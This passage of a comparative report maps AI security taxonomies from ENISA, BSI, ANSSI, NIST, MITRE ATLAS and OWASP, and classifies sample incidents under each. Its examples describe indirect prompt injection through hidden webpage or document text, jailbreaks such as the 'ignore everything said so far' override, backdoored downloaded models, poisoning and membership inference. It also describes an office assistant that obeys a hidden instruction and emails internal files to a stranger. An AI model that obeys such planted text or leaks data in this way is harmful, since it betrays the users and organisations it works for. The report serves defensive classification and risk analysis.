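| Disasters | A sudden accident or natural catastrophe | A flood destroys a data centre |
| Legal | Legal action by others to prohibit something or win compensation | A court bars a company from using a dataset |

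ENISA's groups separate threats by cause and would suit almost any computer system, but they are much less helpful for telling attacks on AI apart. Evasion, poisoning and model theft are all malicious, so most of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy would fall into the first group. The AI-specific information is in the individual threats, for which ENISA gives the affected assets, likely impact and lifecycle stage.

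Some threats appear in more than one group because they can happen on purpose or by accident. In one of ENISA's examples, a company insider might sabotage the dataset behind an AI system or carelessly corrupt it without noticing. ENISA's figure of 74 is therefore not comparable with the number of techniques in ATLAS, which contains only what attackers do.

ENISA also lists who might threaten an AI system, including cybercriminals, state-sponsored groups, terrorists, hacktivists, business competitors, and unskilled attackers who use other people's scripts. Insiders are on the list too, including those who mean no harm. ENISA says the list isn't ranked by likelihood.

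The treatment of impact is more ambitious. ENISA assesses how each threat affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, then uses simple rules to derive the effect on ten further properties. The rules are quick to apply but crude. As worded, they imply that a loss of integrity alone may affect at least seven of the ten: authenticity, non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did something), safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and data protection. Because so many attacks on AI compromise integrity, the derived properties rarely help to distinguish one threat from another.

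ENISA's evidence consists of specifications, white papers and research literature, and the agency says it did not try to interpret or evaluate the assumptions in those sources. Its expert working group gave feedback and validated the content. A listed threat is therefore one that somebody has described and the experts found plausible. ENISA says that malicious attacks have already taken place, but the references include work on altered road signs and medical machine learning, both research demonstrations.

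### ENISA's 2021 report on machine learning

ENISA followed up a year later with *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to ENISA's December 2021 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency identified the 40 most commonly used machine learning algorithms, sorted them into a taxonomy, matched threats to the algorithms' vulnerabilities, and listed security controls for each. This supplied much of what the fifth step of the 2020 report had left out, though only for machine learning.

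The report has six classes of threat. Two of them, evasion and poisoning, have their usual meanings. The other four are:

- *Oracle* attacks involve sending a series of inputs and studying the outputs to learn about the model, often in preparation for another attack.
- *Model or data disclosure* is a leak of the model's details or of the data that it handles.
- *Compromise of application components* covers weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as a flawed library.
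- *Failure or malfunction* covers an application that stops working properly, including through human error.

The six classes are much closer to the research literature than the eight groups of 2020. Disasters and legal action no longer have their own class, but "failure or malfunction" can still cover some accidents. The classes can overlap because some describe a method and others a result. If a stranger queries a medical model until it reveals a patient's record, the method is an oracle attack and the result is data disclosure. An incident log based on the six classes would need a rule for such cases.

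ENISA drew on desk research and interviews with members of its AI working group, which had also supported the 2020 report, so the two reports are not independent evidence for each other. ENISA calls the taxonomy of algorithms non-exhaustive. It also leaves unresolved how developers should choose controls without making the system perform worse than it should. Adversarial training, for example, often reduces performance.

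ENISA does not appear to have revised either report. In 2020 it planned to extend its threat landscape to branches of AI other than machine learning, but its 2021 report covered machine learning in more depth instead. Neither scheme has a class for prompt injection, so a user would have to file it under something broader, such as nefarious activity in the 2020 groups or evasion in the 2021 classes.

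### BSI's three classes

BSI's basic scheme has been stable for several years. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of neural networks, already distinguishes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. BSI's *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) introduces developers to the attacks BSI considers most relevant and to possible defences, and warns that it isn't comprehensive.

All three classes of attack could target a model that a social network uses to detect hate speech. In an evasion attack, someone could misspell a slur to get it past the model. In a poisoning attack, someone could report hundreds of harmless posts as hateful so that the next version of the model learns to flag such posts. In a privacy attack, someone could query the model to find out whether a particular private message was in its training data.

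BSI uses "privacy" in the same broad sense as NIST and makes no statement about data protection law. It chose the three classes because they are the most common attacks specific to AI, but does not claim they are the only ones.

The classes come from academic research. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems*, which appears to be the same study that BSI published in 2022, surveys and classifies the literature. It has separate guidelines for defending against evasion, against backdoors and poisoning, and against "information extraction", which BSI calls privacy attacks. The scheme therefore has a solid technical basis, but its classes reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what criminals do.

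### BSI's 28 risks of generative AI

The current edition of BSI's generative AI report places the three classes of attack within a wider list of 28 risks. BSI sorts the risks by source. Nine can arise when people use a model properly, seven come from people who use it for harmful purposes, and 12 come from attacks. The table shows the 16 that BSI does not classify as attacks.

| Number | Origin | Risk | Meaning |
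|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Proper use | Dependency on the developer or operator | Users cannot control the model's availability or security |
| R2 | Proper use | Lack of confidentiality of inputs | The operator may see what users enter or train on it |
| R3 | Proper use | Incorrect response to inputs | The model misreads an input, or treats ordinary text as an instruction |
| R4 | Proper use | Lack of output quality | Errors, outdated information and hallucinations |
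| R5 | Proper use | Problematic and biased outputs | Personal, copyrighted or discriminatory material reappears from training data |
| R6 | Proper use | Insecure generated code | The model's code contains vulnerabilities |
| R7 | Proper use | Lack of reproducibility and explainability | Outputs vary, and nobody can easily see why |
| R8 | Proper use | Automation bias | People trust convincing output too much |
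| R9 | Proper use | Self-reinforcing effects and model collapse | Training on AI-generated data makes later models repetitive or incoherent |
| R10 | Misuse | Fake and falsified content | False news, reviews or evidence |
| R11 | Misuse | Faked identity | Phishing or impersonation of an executive |
| R12 | Misuse | Knowledge for criminal activities | A chatbot explains how to find and exploit a flaw |
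| R13 | Misuse | Re-identification | A model helps to name people in anonymised data |
| R14 | Misuse | Generation of malware | A model writes or improves malicious code |
| R15 | Misuse | Placement of malware | Attackers publish malicious code where coding assistants will recommend it |
| R16 | Misuse | Remote code execution | A model writes code that damages the system running it |

ANSSI's definition of security problems focuses on deliberate malice, so it would exclude many of the risks of proper use. BSI includes these risks because an organisation that adopts a model has to deal with all of them together, and because they can make attacks easier. For example, BSI counts the inability of language models to distinguish instructions from other text as part of R3. A model summarising a web page might therefore follow an imperative sentence that the page's author never meant as an attack,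 and an attacker can exploit the same weakness.

BSI describes misuse as exploiting a model that still works in its original function, so it does not count misuse as an attack on AI in the sense of IT security. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a phishing email and it writes one, this is misuse. If the chatbot refuses and the fraudster tricks it into complying, the trick is an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues use the term in almost the opposite way, since their misuse category requires the attacker to get around a restriction.

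Re-identification shows how an ordinary capability can become harmful. Courts often publish decisions with the names removed, but a decision may still mention places and companies. A model trained on news reports about the same case could match these details to the reports and suggest who was involved. A person could do this by hand, but BSI expects a model to reduce the work significantly.

R15 and R16 are harder to separate from attacks. In BSI's example of R15, an attacker asks a language model to recommend software packages for a programming problem, notices that one of them does not exist, and publishes a malicious package under that name. A developer later asks the model about the same problem, gets the same recommendation and installs the package. The developer is the victim of an attack, although the model has done nothing unusual.

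In BSI's example of R16, a website uses a language model to solve mathematical problems by writing code, which the site then runs. An attacker words a "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database. This person fits BSI's definition of an attacker as someone who deliberately tries to disrupt an IT system or get access to it. BSI still files the case under misuse, and notes that it often goes together with prompt injection. The classification makes sense only if an attack has to target the model, because the damage here is to the application around it.

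In January 2025, BSI found no evidence that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware, and it judged that they could hardly replace the expertise needed to distribute malware successfully. Models have become much better at programming since then, so this assessment should not guide a risk analysis today.

### The 12 attacks on BSI's list

The second table lists the attacks on generative models. BSI divides poisoning attacks by the component the attacker tampers with, because the consequences vary too much to be a useful basis for dividing them.

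| Number | Class | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| R17 | Poisoning | Training data poisoning | Changes or adds content that developers collect for training |
| R18 | Poisoning | Knowledge poisoning | Inserts false content into documents that the model consults |
| R19 | Poisoning | Model or weight poisoning | Alters a model that people share online |
| R20 | Poisoning | Evaluation model poisoning | Manipulates the model or user ratings that guide training |
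| R21 | Poisoning | Poisoning via pre-processing | Manipulates software that rewrites inputs before the model sees them |
| R22 | Privacy | Reconstruction of training data | Recovers training examples, or finds out whether a record was among them |
| R23 | Privacy | Embedding inversion | Recovers text or images from their numerical representation |
| R24 | Privacy | Model theft | Trains a copy on the original model's answers |
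| R25 | Privacy | Extraction of communication data and stored information | Obtains hidden instructions, other users' chats or stored documents |
| R26 | Evasion | Direct prompt manipulation | Words an input to get past safeguards |
| R27 | Evasion | Perturbation of automated content processing | Makes small changes to a text so that a model misclassifies it |
| R28 | Evasion | Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in content that the model will read |

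R21 involves an attack on a component that users may not know exists. Many image generators use a language model to expand a short request into a more detailed one. An attacker who manipulates that language model could make it add a brand name to every request, so the brand would appear in the images even though the image generator itself was working normally.

R18 can be difficult to separate from R28. Both involve planting text in something that the model reads during operation, and the difference seems to lie in what the text does. In BSI's example of indirect prompt injection, the maker of a paid game called MakeMeRich uploads a 20-page datasheet to a gaming forum. A sentence in the middle tells whoever is answering questions to praise the game and its price. A chatbot that searches the forum then recommends it, although similar games are free. If the datasheet had only contained false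 information about the game, the attack would be closer to knowledge poisoning. The operator would have to remove the document in both cases, but a filter that looks for instructions might miss false information.

R18 also illustrates BSI's general warning that countermeasures may introduce new risks. Developers connect a model to a collection of documents so that it hallucinates less, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, but this gives attackers another place to put false information.

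BSI's category of privacy attacks covers embeddings and models as well as training data. Applications often store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Because people cannot read these lists, a company may think they are safe to leave with an outside provider. An attacker who steals enough embeddings, together with some of the original texts, can train a model to turn the numbers back into text. Model theft can be simpler. In one of BSI's examples, someone has a large language model summarise many texts, trains a small model on the results and sells a cheaper summarising service.

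All three evasion attacks work through the input and leave the model's parameters unchanged. BSI describes techniques such as deliberate misspellings, meaningless strings of characters, and instructions hidden in a single frame of a video. An attacker can also split a harmful request between a text and an image. Neither part looks suspicious alone, so a filter that checks them separately may let both through.

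BSI distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the safeguard each defeats. A jailbreak gets past restrictions developers have trained into the model, whereas a prompt injection overrides written instructions that accompany the user's request. In one example, an image generator refuses to show the health secretary smoking but complies when the user asks for a picture of "my brother Tom", who looks exactly like the health secretary. BSI calls this a jailbreak because the developers had trained the refusal into the model. In another example, a user tells a chatbot to ignore everything said so far and gets an article claiming that domestic cats are dogs. This is a prompt injection because the rule against misinformation was only a written instruction. Outsiders often cannot tell which safeguard a company uses, so testers may struggle to apply the distinction to a commercial chatbot.

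BSI renumbered its risks between editions, so a reference to "BSI R8" is ambiguous without a date. In the April 2024 edition, which covered only language models, R8 was a model's tendency to interpret text as an instruction. In the January 2025 edition, R8 is automation bias, and the old R8 has become part of R3. Both editions list 28 risks, which makes confusing the two editions harder to notice, but the 2024 edition divided them differently, with 11 under proper use, seven under misuse and ten under attacks. BSI includes a table that matches the old numbers to the new ones.

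BSI cites sources for individual risks, mostly research papers but also publications by Europol, security companies, OWASP and NIST. Many of the papers describe experiments in which researchers carried out the attack, which is stronger support than expert opinion alone. But BSI's own examples are invented scenarios, and its report has no incident data comparable to OWASP's. Within each category, BSI numbers the risks by when they arise in the lifecycle, not by severity.

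Christian Berghoff of BSI belonged to the working group that supported ENISA's 2020 report, and he co-wrote BSI's April 2024 edition. The two agencies therefore agree partly because they cooperated.

### BSI's 2025 guide on evasion attacks

In November 2025, BSI published a separate guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. It is intended for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities, according to Paganini's *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (2025).

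The guide's title may mislead people who know the term "evasion" from image recognition. The guide uses it in BSI's broader sense, which includes prompt injections and jailbreaks, as Hussain explains in *BSI*, a blog post for the vendor ayedo. The broader sense is technically logical because in each case the attacker changes the model's input, not the model itself. But a security team searching for guidance on prompt injection could easily overlook the guide.

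The guide describes attacks in more detail than a single label allows. Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a summary on the website of a German crime prevention congress, lists six parameters. An attack from BSI's January report can illustrate them. A web page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, that tells any chatbot summarising the page to get the visitor to enter an email address.

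- *Objective:* to collect email addresses for phishing.
- *Mechanism:* an instruction that the chatbot mistakes for part of its task.
- *Obfuscation:* white text that visitors cannot see.
- *Entry point:* the web page that the chatbot reads.
- *Attacked component:* the language model behind the browser plug-in.
- *Attacker's position:* an outsider who controls the page but has no access to the plug-in.

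This description is more useful to a defender than "indirect prompt injection" because each parameter suggests a possible countermeasure. A filter could remove invisible text, or the plug-in could refuse to ask for personal details. An attacker who changes the colour of the letters defeats the filter but not the restriction on the plug-in. Testers can also use the six parameters to state which variants they have covered.

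The countermeasures in BSI's guide include technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational measures, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. BSI warns that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against these attacks, especially when the instructions are hidden in websites, emails or code files. Its 2023 warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had already described the problem as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications. If the vulnerability is intrinsic, the guide's measures can reduce the risk but not remove its cause.

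Präventionstag says that BSI compiled the findings from public sources and that the guide's contribution is its systematic approach. The evidence for individual attacks is therefore only as strong as those sources.

### ANSSI's three categories

ANSSI begins with the principle that a generative AI system is first of all an ordinary business application and needs the same basic security as any other. It then adds three categories of attack that are specific to generative AI:

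- *Manipulation* means using malicious queries to hijack the behaviour of a system in production. The result may be an unexpected answer, a dangerous action or a denial of service.
- *Infection* means altering the training data or inserting a backdoor during the training phase.
- *Exfiltration* means stealing information about a system in production, such as its training data, its users' data or the model's parameters.

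ANSSI credits these categories to *Petite taxonomie des attaques des systèmes d'IA* ("A short taxonomy of attacks on AI systems"), an article on the website of LINC, the innovation laboratory of France's data protection authority, CNIL. Although the classification comes from CNIL, ANSSI leaves the protection of personal data out of its guide because it considers the subject outside its expertise. Security and data protection overlap most clearly in exfiltration, since stolen training data may contain personal information.

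ANSSI's names are easier to understand than "evasion" or "poisoning" for a manager without a background in machine learning. "Exfiltration" is also less ambiguous than "privacy attack", because it clearly includes the theft of trade secrets. However, each category combines a method, an aim and a phase of the lifecycle, and an attack may not match a single category on all three. For instance, ANSSI says that an attacker can use adversarial queries to extract training data, which resembles manipulation in its method but has exfiltration as its aim.

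### Six points of attack

ANSSI illustrates the threats with six numbered scenarios on a diagram of a generative AI system but does not assign them to the three categories. The last column of the table gives the closest category for each scenario, based on ANSSI's definitions.

| Scenario | What the attacker has access to | What the attacker does | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source of training data | Poisons the data, for example so that a particular query later triggers a malicious action | Infection |
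| 2 | The development environment | Inserts a backdoor by changing the model's parameters or a component's configuration | Infection |
| 3 | An external service that tests the system before deployment | Sends a misleading or malicious result to the integration process | None |
| 4 | The finished system, through queries | Extracts training data or other users' queries, or causes a denial of service | Exfiltration or manipulation |
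| 5 | An external resource that the system consults | Sends back malicious content, such as a link to a harmful website | Manipulation |
| 6 | A plugin that the system uses | Injects commands when the system acts on another application | Manipulation |

Scenario 3 does not fit any category because of how ANSSI defines them. The guide divides the lifecycle into training, deployment and production, but it assigns infection to training and the other two categories to production, so an attack on the deployment phase has no obvious place. For example, a company might send a new model to an outside testing service before release. An intruder at that service could falsely report that the model passed, and the company would then install it. The intruder would not have altered the training data, sent a malicious query or stolen anything.

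Scenarios 5 and 6 also fit the manipulation category only loosely. ANSSI defines manipulation as the use of malicious queries, but the user in these scenarios may ask an innocent question. In scenario 6, a user might ask an assistant to draft an email, and an attacker who controls the plugin inserts malicious code into the body. A strict reader would need to extend the definition to anything that enters the system during production, which would also cover indirect prompt injection.

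The scenarios are more practical than the categories because they show where a company can intervene. In scenarios 1, 3, 5 and 6, the attacker may never access the company's own computers, so a strong firewall would not be enough. The consequences that most worry ANSSI include stolen model parameters, damage to an organisation's reputation, and attacks that spread from the AI system to other applications, such as internal email. They also include sabotage through vulnerabilities in model-generated code, which matters to any company whose programmers use an AI assistant.

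The guide covers the threats known when ANSSI published it in April 2024. Its six scenarios are examples, and ANSSI cites no actual attack for any of them. ANSSI relies mainly on the work of other public bodies, especially the CNIL taxonomy, and on its own experience of securing ordinary computer systems. That experience is probably most relevant to scenarios 2, 3 and 6, in which the attacker has to compromise conventional software or services.

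### Traceability as a security requirement

Information security traditionally rests on three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. ANSSI applies all three to AI and adds traceability.

| Requirement | What the organisation has to protect against |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Leaks of training data, user queries, model parameters or internal documents |
| Integrity | Unexpected changes in behaviour through the model, its training data or supporting software |
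| Availability | Denial of service and deliberate loss of performance |
| Traceability | Being unable to explain results or establish who did what |

ANSSI defines traceability as accountability for actions on the system combined with "explicability", a concept it takes from CNIL. Explicability means being able to identify the criteria the system took into account when it produced a result. The purpose is to help with investigation and repair after an incident.

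If an assistant emails a customer list to a stranger, investigators can use good logs to find out who made the request, which documents the system retrieved and which plugin sent the message. The logs may not show why the model sent the list, particularly if one of the documents contained a hidden instruction. BSI includes this problem in its own list and warns that a lack of explainability can prevent users from noticing that an indirect prompt injection has influenced an answer.

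An organisation can achieve one part of traceability, recording queries, retrieved documents and actions, with established technology. The other part, explaining a large model's answer, remains a research problem. BSI describes several methods, such as changing parts of an input to see how the output responds. It notes that researchers dispute the validity of explanations based on a model's attention mechanism, which determines how heavily the model weighs each part of the input.

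ENISA's 2020 report treats explainability and accountability as separate properties. A company could meet the accountability half of ANSSI's requirement with careful logging and still be unable to guarantee explainability. None of ANSSI's six scenarios involves an attack on traceability, such as an intruder deleting the logs.

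## Where does the same attack land in each scheme?

Classifying the same cases under all six schemes helps show how far they agree. The five cases below are a sticker that makes a classifier misread a road sign, a downloaded model that carries a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes an office assistant leak files, a query that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, and a model that fails with no attacker present.

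Some publishers have more than one list, so the choice of list affects the result. The comparison uses the index of NIST's 2025 taxonomy, the techniques in MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications. For ENISA it uses the six classes of 2021, because the eight groups of 2020 would put every deliberate attack compared here under "nefarious activity" or "eavesdropping". For BSI it uses the three classes and 28 numbered risks, and for ANSSI the categories of manipulation, infection and exfiltration.

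### A sticker on a road sign

NIST (2025) cites a demonstration of this attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on road signs and got a classifier to misread them. The pattern had to work under different physical conditions, which makes it harder to design than a change to a single digital photograph.

In NIST's index this is evasion (.022), because the attacker changes an input to a deployed model, which then misclassifies it. If the attacker designed the pattern only by querying the model, the narrower entry for black-box evasion (.025) fits better. ENISA's 2021 evasion class also covers the case. In ATLAS, an analyst can combine the technique for evading a model with the one for reaching a model through the physical environment it observes. The record would then show that the attacker never touched the car's computer network.

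BSI also calls the attack evasion, but none of the 28 risks in the 2025 list fits, because the list is about generative models. The nearest is R27, which concerns small changes to text. BSI mentions "classical" evasion in image classification only for comparison, saying that some manipulated images for generative models closely resemble it.

OWASP's LLM list has no entry for the sticker on a road sign, although its old draft list for machine learning has one for input manipulation. The CNIL article behind ANSSI's categories is about AI systems in general, so "manipulation" could cover this attack, but a carmaker would be using ANSSI's guide outside its scope.

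NIST's and BSI's labels for the same fraud can differ and both be correct, because they apply to different models. ID.me is a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities. According to NIST, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people who wore masks or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. NIST counts these as evasion because the target was the face recognition model. An analyst who started from the deepfake would find BSI's R11, faked identity, which BSI classifies as misuse of the generative model that produced the fake.

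### A downloaded model with a backdoor

A firm downloads a free language model from a public repository. The model works normally, except that it gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain phrase.

Two entries in NIST's index fit. Backdoor poisoning (.023) describes what is wrong with the model, and model poisoning under the supply chain heading (.051) describes how the problem reached the firm. For an image classifier, a third entry could also fit, because the predictive branch lists model poisoning as an integrity violation (.026). The choice depends partly on whether the attacker altered the training data or edited the parameters. The firm usually can't tell, so .051 is the safer label until someone investigates.

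BSI covers the whole case with one risk, R19 (model or weight poisoning). It includes direct changes to a model's weights, code that an attacker adds to the file, and models that someone retrains on harmful data and redistributes. The firm can use the label without knowing which of these happened. BSI adds that many people and companies may have worked on a shared model, which can make it hard to trace a vulnerability to one of them.

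ANSSI's infection category covers backdoors inserted during training. It fits a case where the provider trained the backdoor into the model, but fits less well if someone tampered with the finished model before the firm downloaded it. ANSSI treats a third-party model as a possible supply chain risk, and suggests auditing it or keeping it out of critical applications.

The other three schemes each have at least two places for the case. In OWASP, both supply chain, ranked fourth, and data and model poisoning, ranked fifth, apply. In ENISA, the case fits under poisoning, and also under compromise of application components if the firm regards the model as a component of its application. ATLAS has techniques for compromising the supply chain and for tampering with a model, and the analyst doesn't have to choose between them because an ATLAS record is a sequence and can include both.

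### A hidden instruction that leaks files

An employee asks an office assistant to summarise a document from outside the company. The document contains an instruction that the employee cannot see. The assistant follows it and sends internal files to a stranger.

BSI classifies the method and the result of this attack as separate risks. The instruction in the document is R28, indirect prompt injection. The leak falls under R25, in a subtype called knowledge base extraction, which covers documents that the system copies into the model's prompt. BSI cross-references the two risks and notes that attackers often use indirect prompt injection to extract chat histories. But R28 belongs to the evasion class and R25 to the privacy class, so an annual report based on BSI's classes could count this incident under either or both.

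NIST lists indirect prompt injection (.015) under availability, integrity and privacy. The leak suggests the privacy category, where the index also has an entry for compromising connected resources (.039). That entry fits because the assistant has access to the company's files.

With ANSSI's categories, the analyst has to choose between manipulation and exfiltration. Manipulation has to be stretched somewhat to fit, as it did for ANSSI's plugin scenario. Exfiltration fits the result better, since ANSSI's security requirements include protecting additional internal data from leaks. ANSSI also observes that content from uncontrolled sources, such as an email, causes more trouble when the system acts without human approval. Neither category records whether anyone approved sending the files, which an investigator would want to know.

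The top three entries on OWASP's list all apply. The method is prompt injection, the result is sensitive information disclosure, and excessive agency applies if the assistant had permission to send files that it didn't need to send. A database that allows only one category per incident would leave out two of the three. This matters for the ranking because a quarter of its weight now comes from incident records.

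ATLAS handles the case as a sequence of indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration. ENISA's 2021 classes cover only the result, under data disclosure.

### A query about one person's record

A clinic fine-tunes a language model on patients' letters. An outsider queries the model and works out from its answers that a particular man's letter was among them. The outsider may learn nothing else, but if the clinic treats only one disease, this reveals his diagnosis, which has consequences under data protection law.

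NIST has a dedicated entry for membership inference (.033), with the same identifier in its predictive and generative branches. ATLAS also has its own technique for it, listed among the ways of extracting information through a model's interface.

BSI puts the attack under R22, reconstruction of training data. The text of R22 mentions membership inference, but the title is misleading because the outsider hasn't reconstructed anything. Someone who read only the list of risks could easily conclude that BSI had left the attack out.

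In ANSSI's guide, membership inference clearly falls under exfiltration and no other category. The guide mentions the attack twice, once to warn that it can work even against anonymised or synthetic training data, and once to explain that an attacker who obtains a model's parameters may be able to use them for membership inference. ANSSI's general advice is to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could get at its training data, and to train only on data that the users are entitled to see, so a clinic that followed this advice would not let outsiders query the model.

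Membership inference could fit two ENISA categories, oracle attack for its method and data disclosure for its result. It only partly matches OWASP's sensitive information disclosure, which covers applications that reveal confidential data, whereas each answer in a membership inference attack may look harmless on its own. OWASP's older machine learning list has a separate entry for membership inference.

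### A failure with no attacker

An employee asks the assistant how much notice a contract requires. Nobody has tampered with anything, but the assistant says three months when the contract says one, and the employee relies on the answer.

NIST explicitly excludes this kind of failure, giving inaccuracy as an example. Its generative index has an entry called "misaligned outputs" (.027), but that entry concerns attacks. ATLAS doesn't cover the failure because nobody used a technique. OWASP classifies it as misinformation, and ENISA classifies it as a failure or malfunction.

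BSI's scheme has several places for this case. The assistant may have misread the contract (R3) or read it correctly but answered poorly (R4), and the employee trusted it too much (R8). These problems have different remedies, and BSI is the only one of the six publishers whose scheme separates them.

ANSSI excludes data quality and model performance from its guide, so an organisation could not report this failure under any of its three categories. Some of the guide's recommendations would still help. R24 is to test the quality of a system's answers before deployment, and R15 is to provide a way for staff to do the work without AI if the answers become unreliable.

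An attack is hard to distinguish from a failure if the hidden instruction is replaced with an innocent one. Suppose a supplier's email ends with "please forward the current price list to everyone on this thread", which the supplier meant for a human colleague. The assistant obeys and sends confidential prices to competitors. Technically, this is almost the same event as the leak from the hidden instruction. BSI would file the innocent version under R3, as a risk of proper use, and the malicious one under R28, as an attack. NIST has a class only for the malicious version. The classification therefore depends on the sender's intent, which an incident team may never learn, even if it finds out within an hour what the assistant did.

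### The crosswalk

The table uses four marks:

- *Exact* means that one category covers the case without stretching its definition, even if the category also covers other attacks.
- *Partial* means that the closest category covers only part of the case or needs a generous reading.
- *Several* means that two or more categories fit.
- *None* means that the case has no category or is outside the document's scope.

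The marks are judgements based on each publisher's definitions, and a careful reader could defend a different mark in some cells.

| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM list | ENISA 2021 | BSI | ANSSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a road sign | Exact: evasion (.022) | Exact: evasion of a model | None | Exact: evasion | Exact: evasion class, but no numbered risk | None |
| Downloaded model with a backdoor | Several: backdoor poisoning (.023), model poisoning (.051) | Several: supply chain compromise, tampering with a model | Several: supply chain, data and model poisoning | Several: poisoning, compromise of application components | Exact: R19 | Partial: infection |
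| Hidden instruction that leaks files | Several: indirect prompt injection (.015), compromise of connected resources (.039) | Several: indirect prompt injection, exfiltration | Several: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency | Partial: data disclosure | Several: R28, R25 | Several: manipulation, exfiltration |
| Query about one person's record | Exact: membership inference (.033) | Exact: membership inference | Partial: sensitive information disclosure | Several: oracle, data disclosure | Exact: R22 | Exact: exfiltration |
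| Failure with no attacker | None | None | Exact: misinformation | Exact: failure or malfunction | Several: R3, R4, R8 | None |

Of the 30 cells, 11 are exact matches. Eight of these are for the sticker and the membership query, in which the attacker works only through the model's inputs. The backdoor and the hidden instruction depend on things around the model, such as a repository, an outside document or the assistant's permissions, and together they have one exact match. Most of the categories come from research on models, so incidents in complete systems tend to fall across two or more categories. Office assistants are complete systems, so such overlaps will probably become more common as companies use more of these assistants.

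When an attack matches several entries, the matches mean something different in ATLAS than in the other schemes. Two techniques in an ATLAS record are two steps of one operation, whereas two categories in OWASP's list or ENISA's are competing descriptions of the same attack, so two analysts could classify it differently.

### Evasion, oracle, manipulation and privacy

Four words cause most of the confusion when people compare these documents.

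**Evasion.** NIST lists evasion only for predictive AI, while BSI also uses the term for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The sticker therefore counts as evasion in both schemes, but the hidden instruction does only in BSI's. The Decoder's article on BSI's 2025 guide describes "evasion attacks" entirely in terms of hidden instructions. If a German agency reported a rise in evasion attacks, an American reader might picture altered images when the agency mostly meant prompt injection.

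NIST does not use "evasion" entirely consistently. Its section on evasion of predictive AI includes an attack in which someone draws a forbidden term in ASCII art (a picture made of keyboard characters), and a chatbot gives harmful information that it would have withheld had the term been in plain English. BSI would file this under R26, direct prompt manipulation, and it belongs under misuse in NIST's generative branch. By placing it under evasion, NIST uses the term much as BSI does.

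In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answer. ENISA uses "oracle" for attacks that involve querying a model, whereas NIST classifies such attacks by their purpose. An ENISA oracle attack could therefore be membership inference, model extraction or preparation for black-box evasion in NIST's terms, so the ENISA label alone doesn't identify the attacker's goal.

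ANSSI recommends that a generative system return only text, without prediction scores, because scores help attackers extract information. For classifiers, NIST separates attacks that use a model's scores from "decision-based" attacks, which need only its final label. Hiding a classifier's scores stops the attacks that depend on them, but an attacker who can see the labels can still use decision-based attacks.

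ANSSI reserves "manipulation" for attacks on a system in production, but BSI uses the word more loosely. BSI's section on poisoning describes direct and indirect manipulation of a model, and its R26 is called direct prompt manipulation. A reader used to ANSSI's definition therefore can't assume that the training data is intact when BSI uses the word. The original texts are safer for settling a dispute over a definition, because ANSSI calls its English guide a courtesy translation and accepts only the French as the reference, while BSI used a language model to help produce its English text and then proofread the result.

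Denial of service through malicious queries is manipulation for ANSSI, but NIST would file it under availability and OWASP under unbounded consumption.

**Privacy.** BSI and NIST both count copying a competitor's model as a privacy attack, although NIST separates such "model privacy attacks" from attacks on data. The files leaked by the office assistant might include staff records, but a BSI user could still report the leak as evasion. A data protection officer who asked the security team only for "privacy attacks" could therefore receive a case that doesn't concern personal data and miss one that does.

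### Published crosswalks

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP's description names NIST, ISO, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act among the frameworks, but not BSI or ANSSI. According to OWASP's announcement, the 2026 LLM list also has its own expanded mappings to NIST, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses.

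Unlike the table above, the OWASP crosswalk matches each risk to the controls that address it. Someone who finds prompt injection in a product can use it to see which requirements in other frameworks are relevant, and an auditor can use it to look for gaps. It is not designed to show whether a German analyst's "evasion" and an American analyst's "prompt injection" are the same incident.

PkgStats' *genai security crosswalk*, a software package listing, shows what appears to be an earlier version. That version had three source lists with 41 entries in total, so if those lists have kept their length, the fourth list added ten. The frameworks include the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and a NIST publication on industrial control systems. All three are about managing risk, so a tick beside "NIST" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has matched the entry to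 the attack classes in NIST's taxonomy. Similarly, the ENISA framework listed is its multilayer framework of good practices, not either of its two threat taxonomies. The package also used the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, whose entries have since changed order.

Packt's *AI threat taxonomy mapping*, an extract from a book on attacks against AI, shows closer agreement between schemes than the table here. It matches most threats in the book's own library one to one with NIST's 2023 edition, including evasion, backdoors, model extraction, prompt injection and data disclosure. This agrees with the table for the sticker but not for the hidden instruction, because the extract matches threat names while the table compares incidents. "Prompt injection" and "data disclosure" may each have a counterpart in another scheme, but an assistant that leaks files after a prompt injection belongs under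 both. The book also has more detailed entries for supply chain attacks than NIST and includes conventional cyber threats, which is consistent with the uncertainty about where to file the downloaded model.

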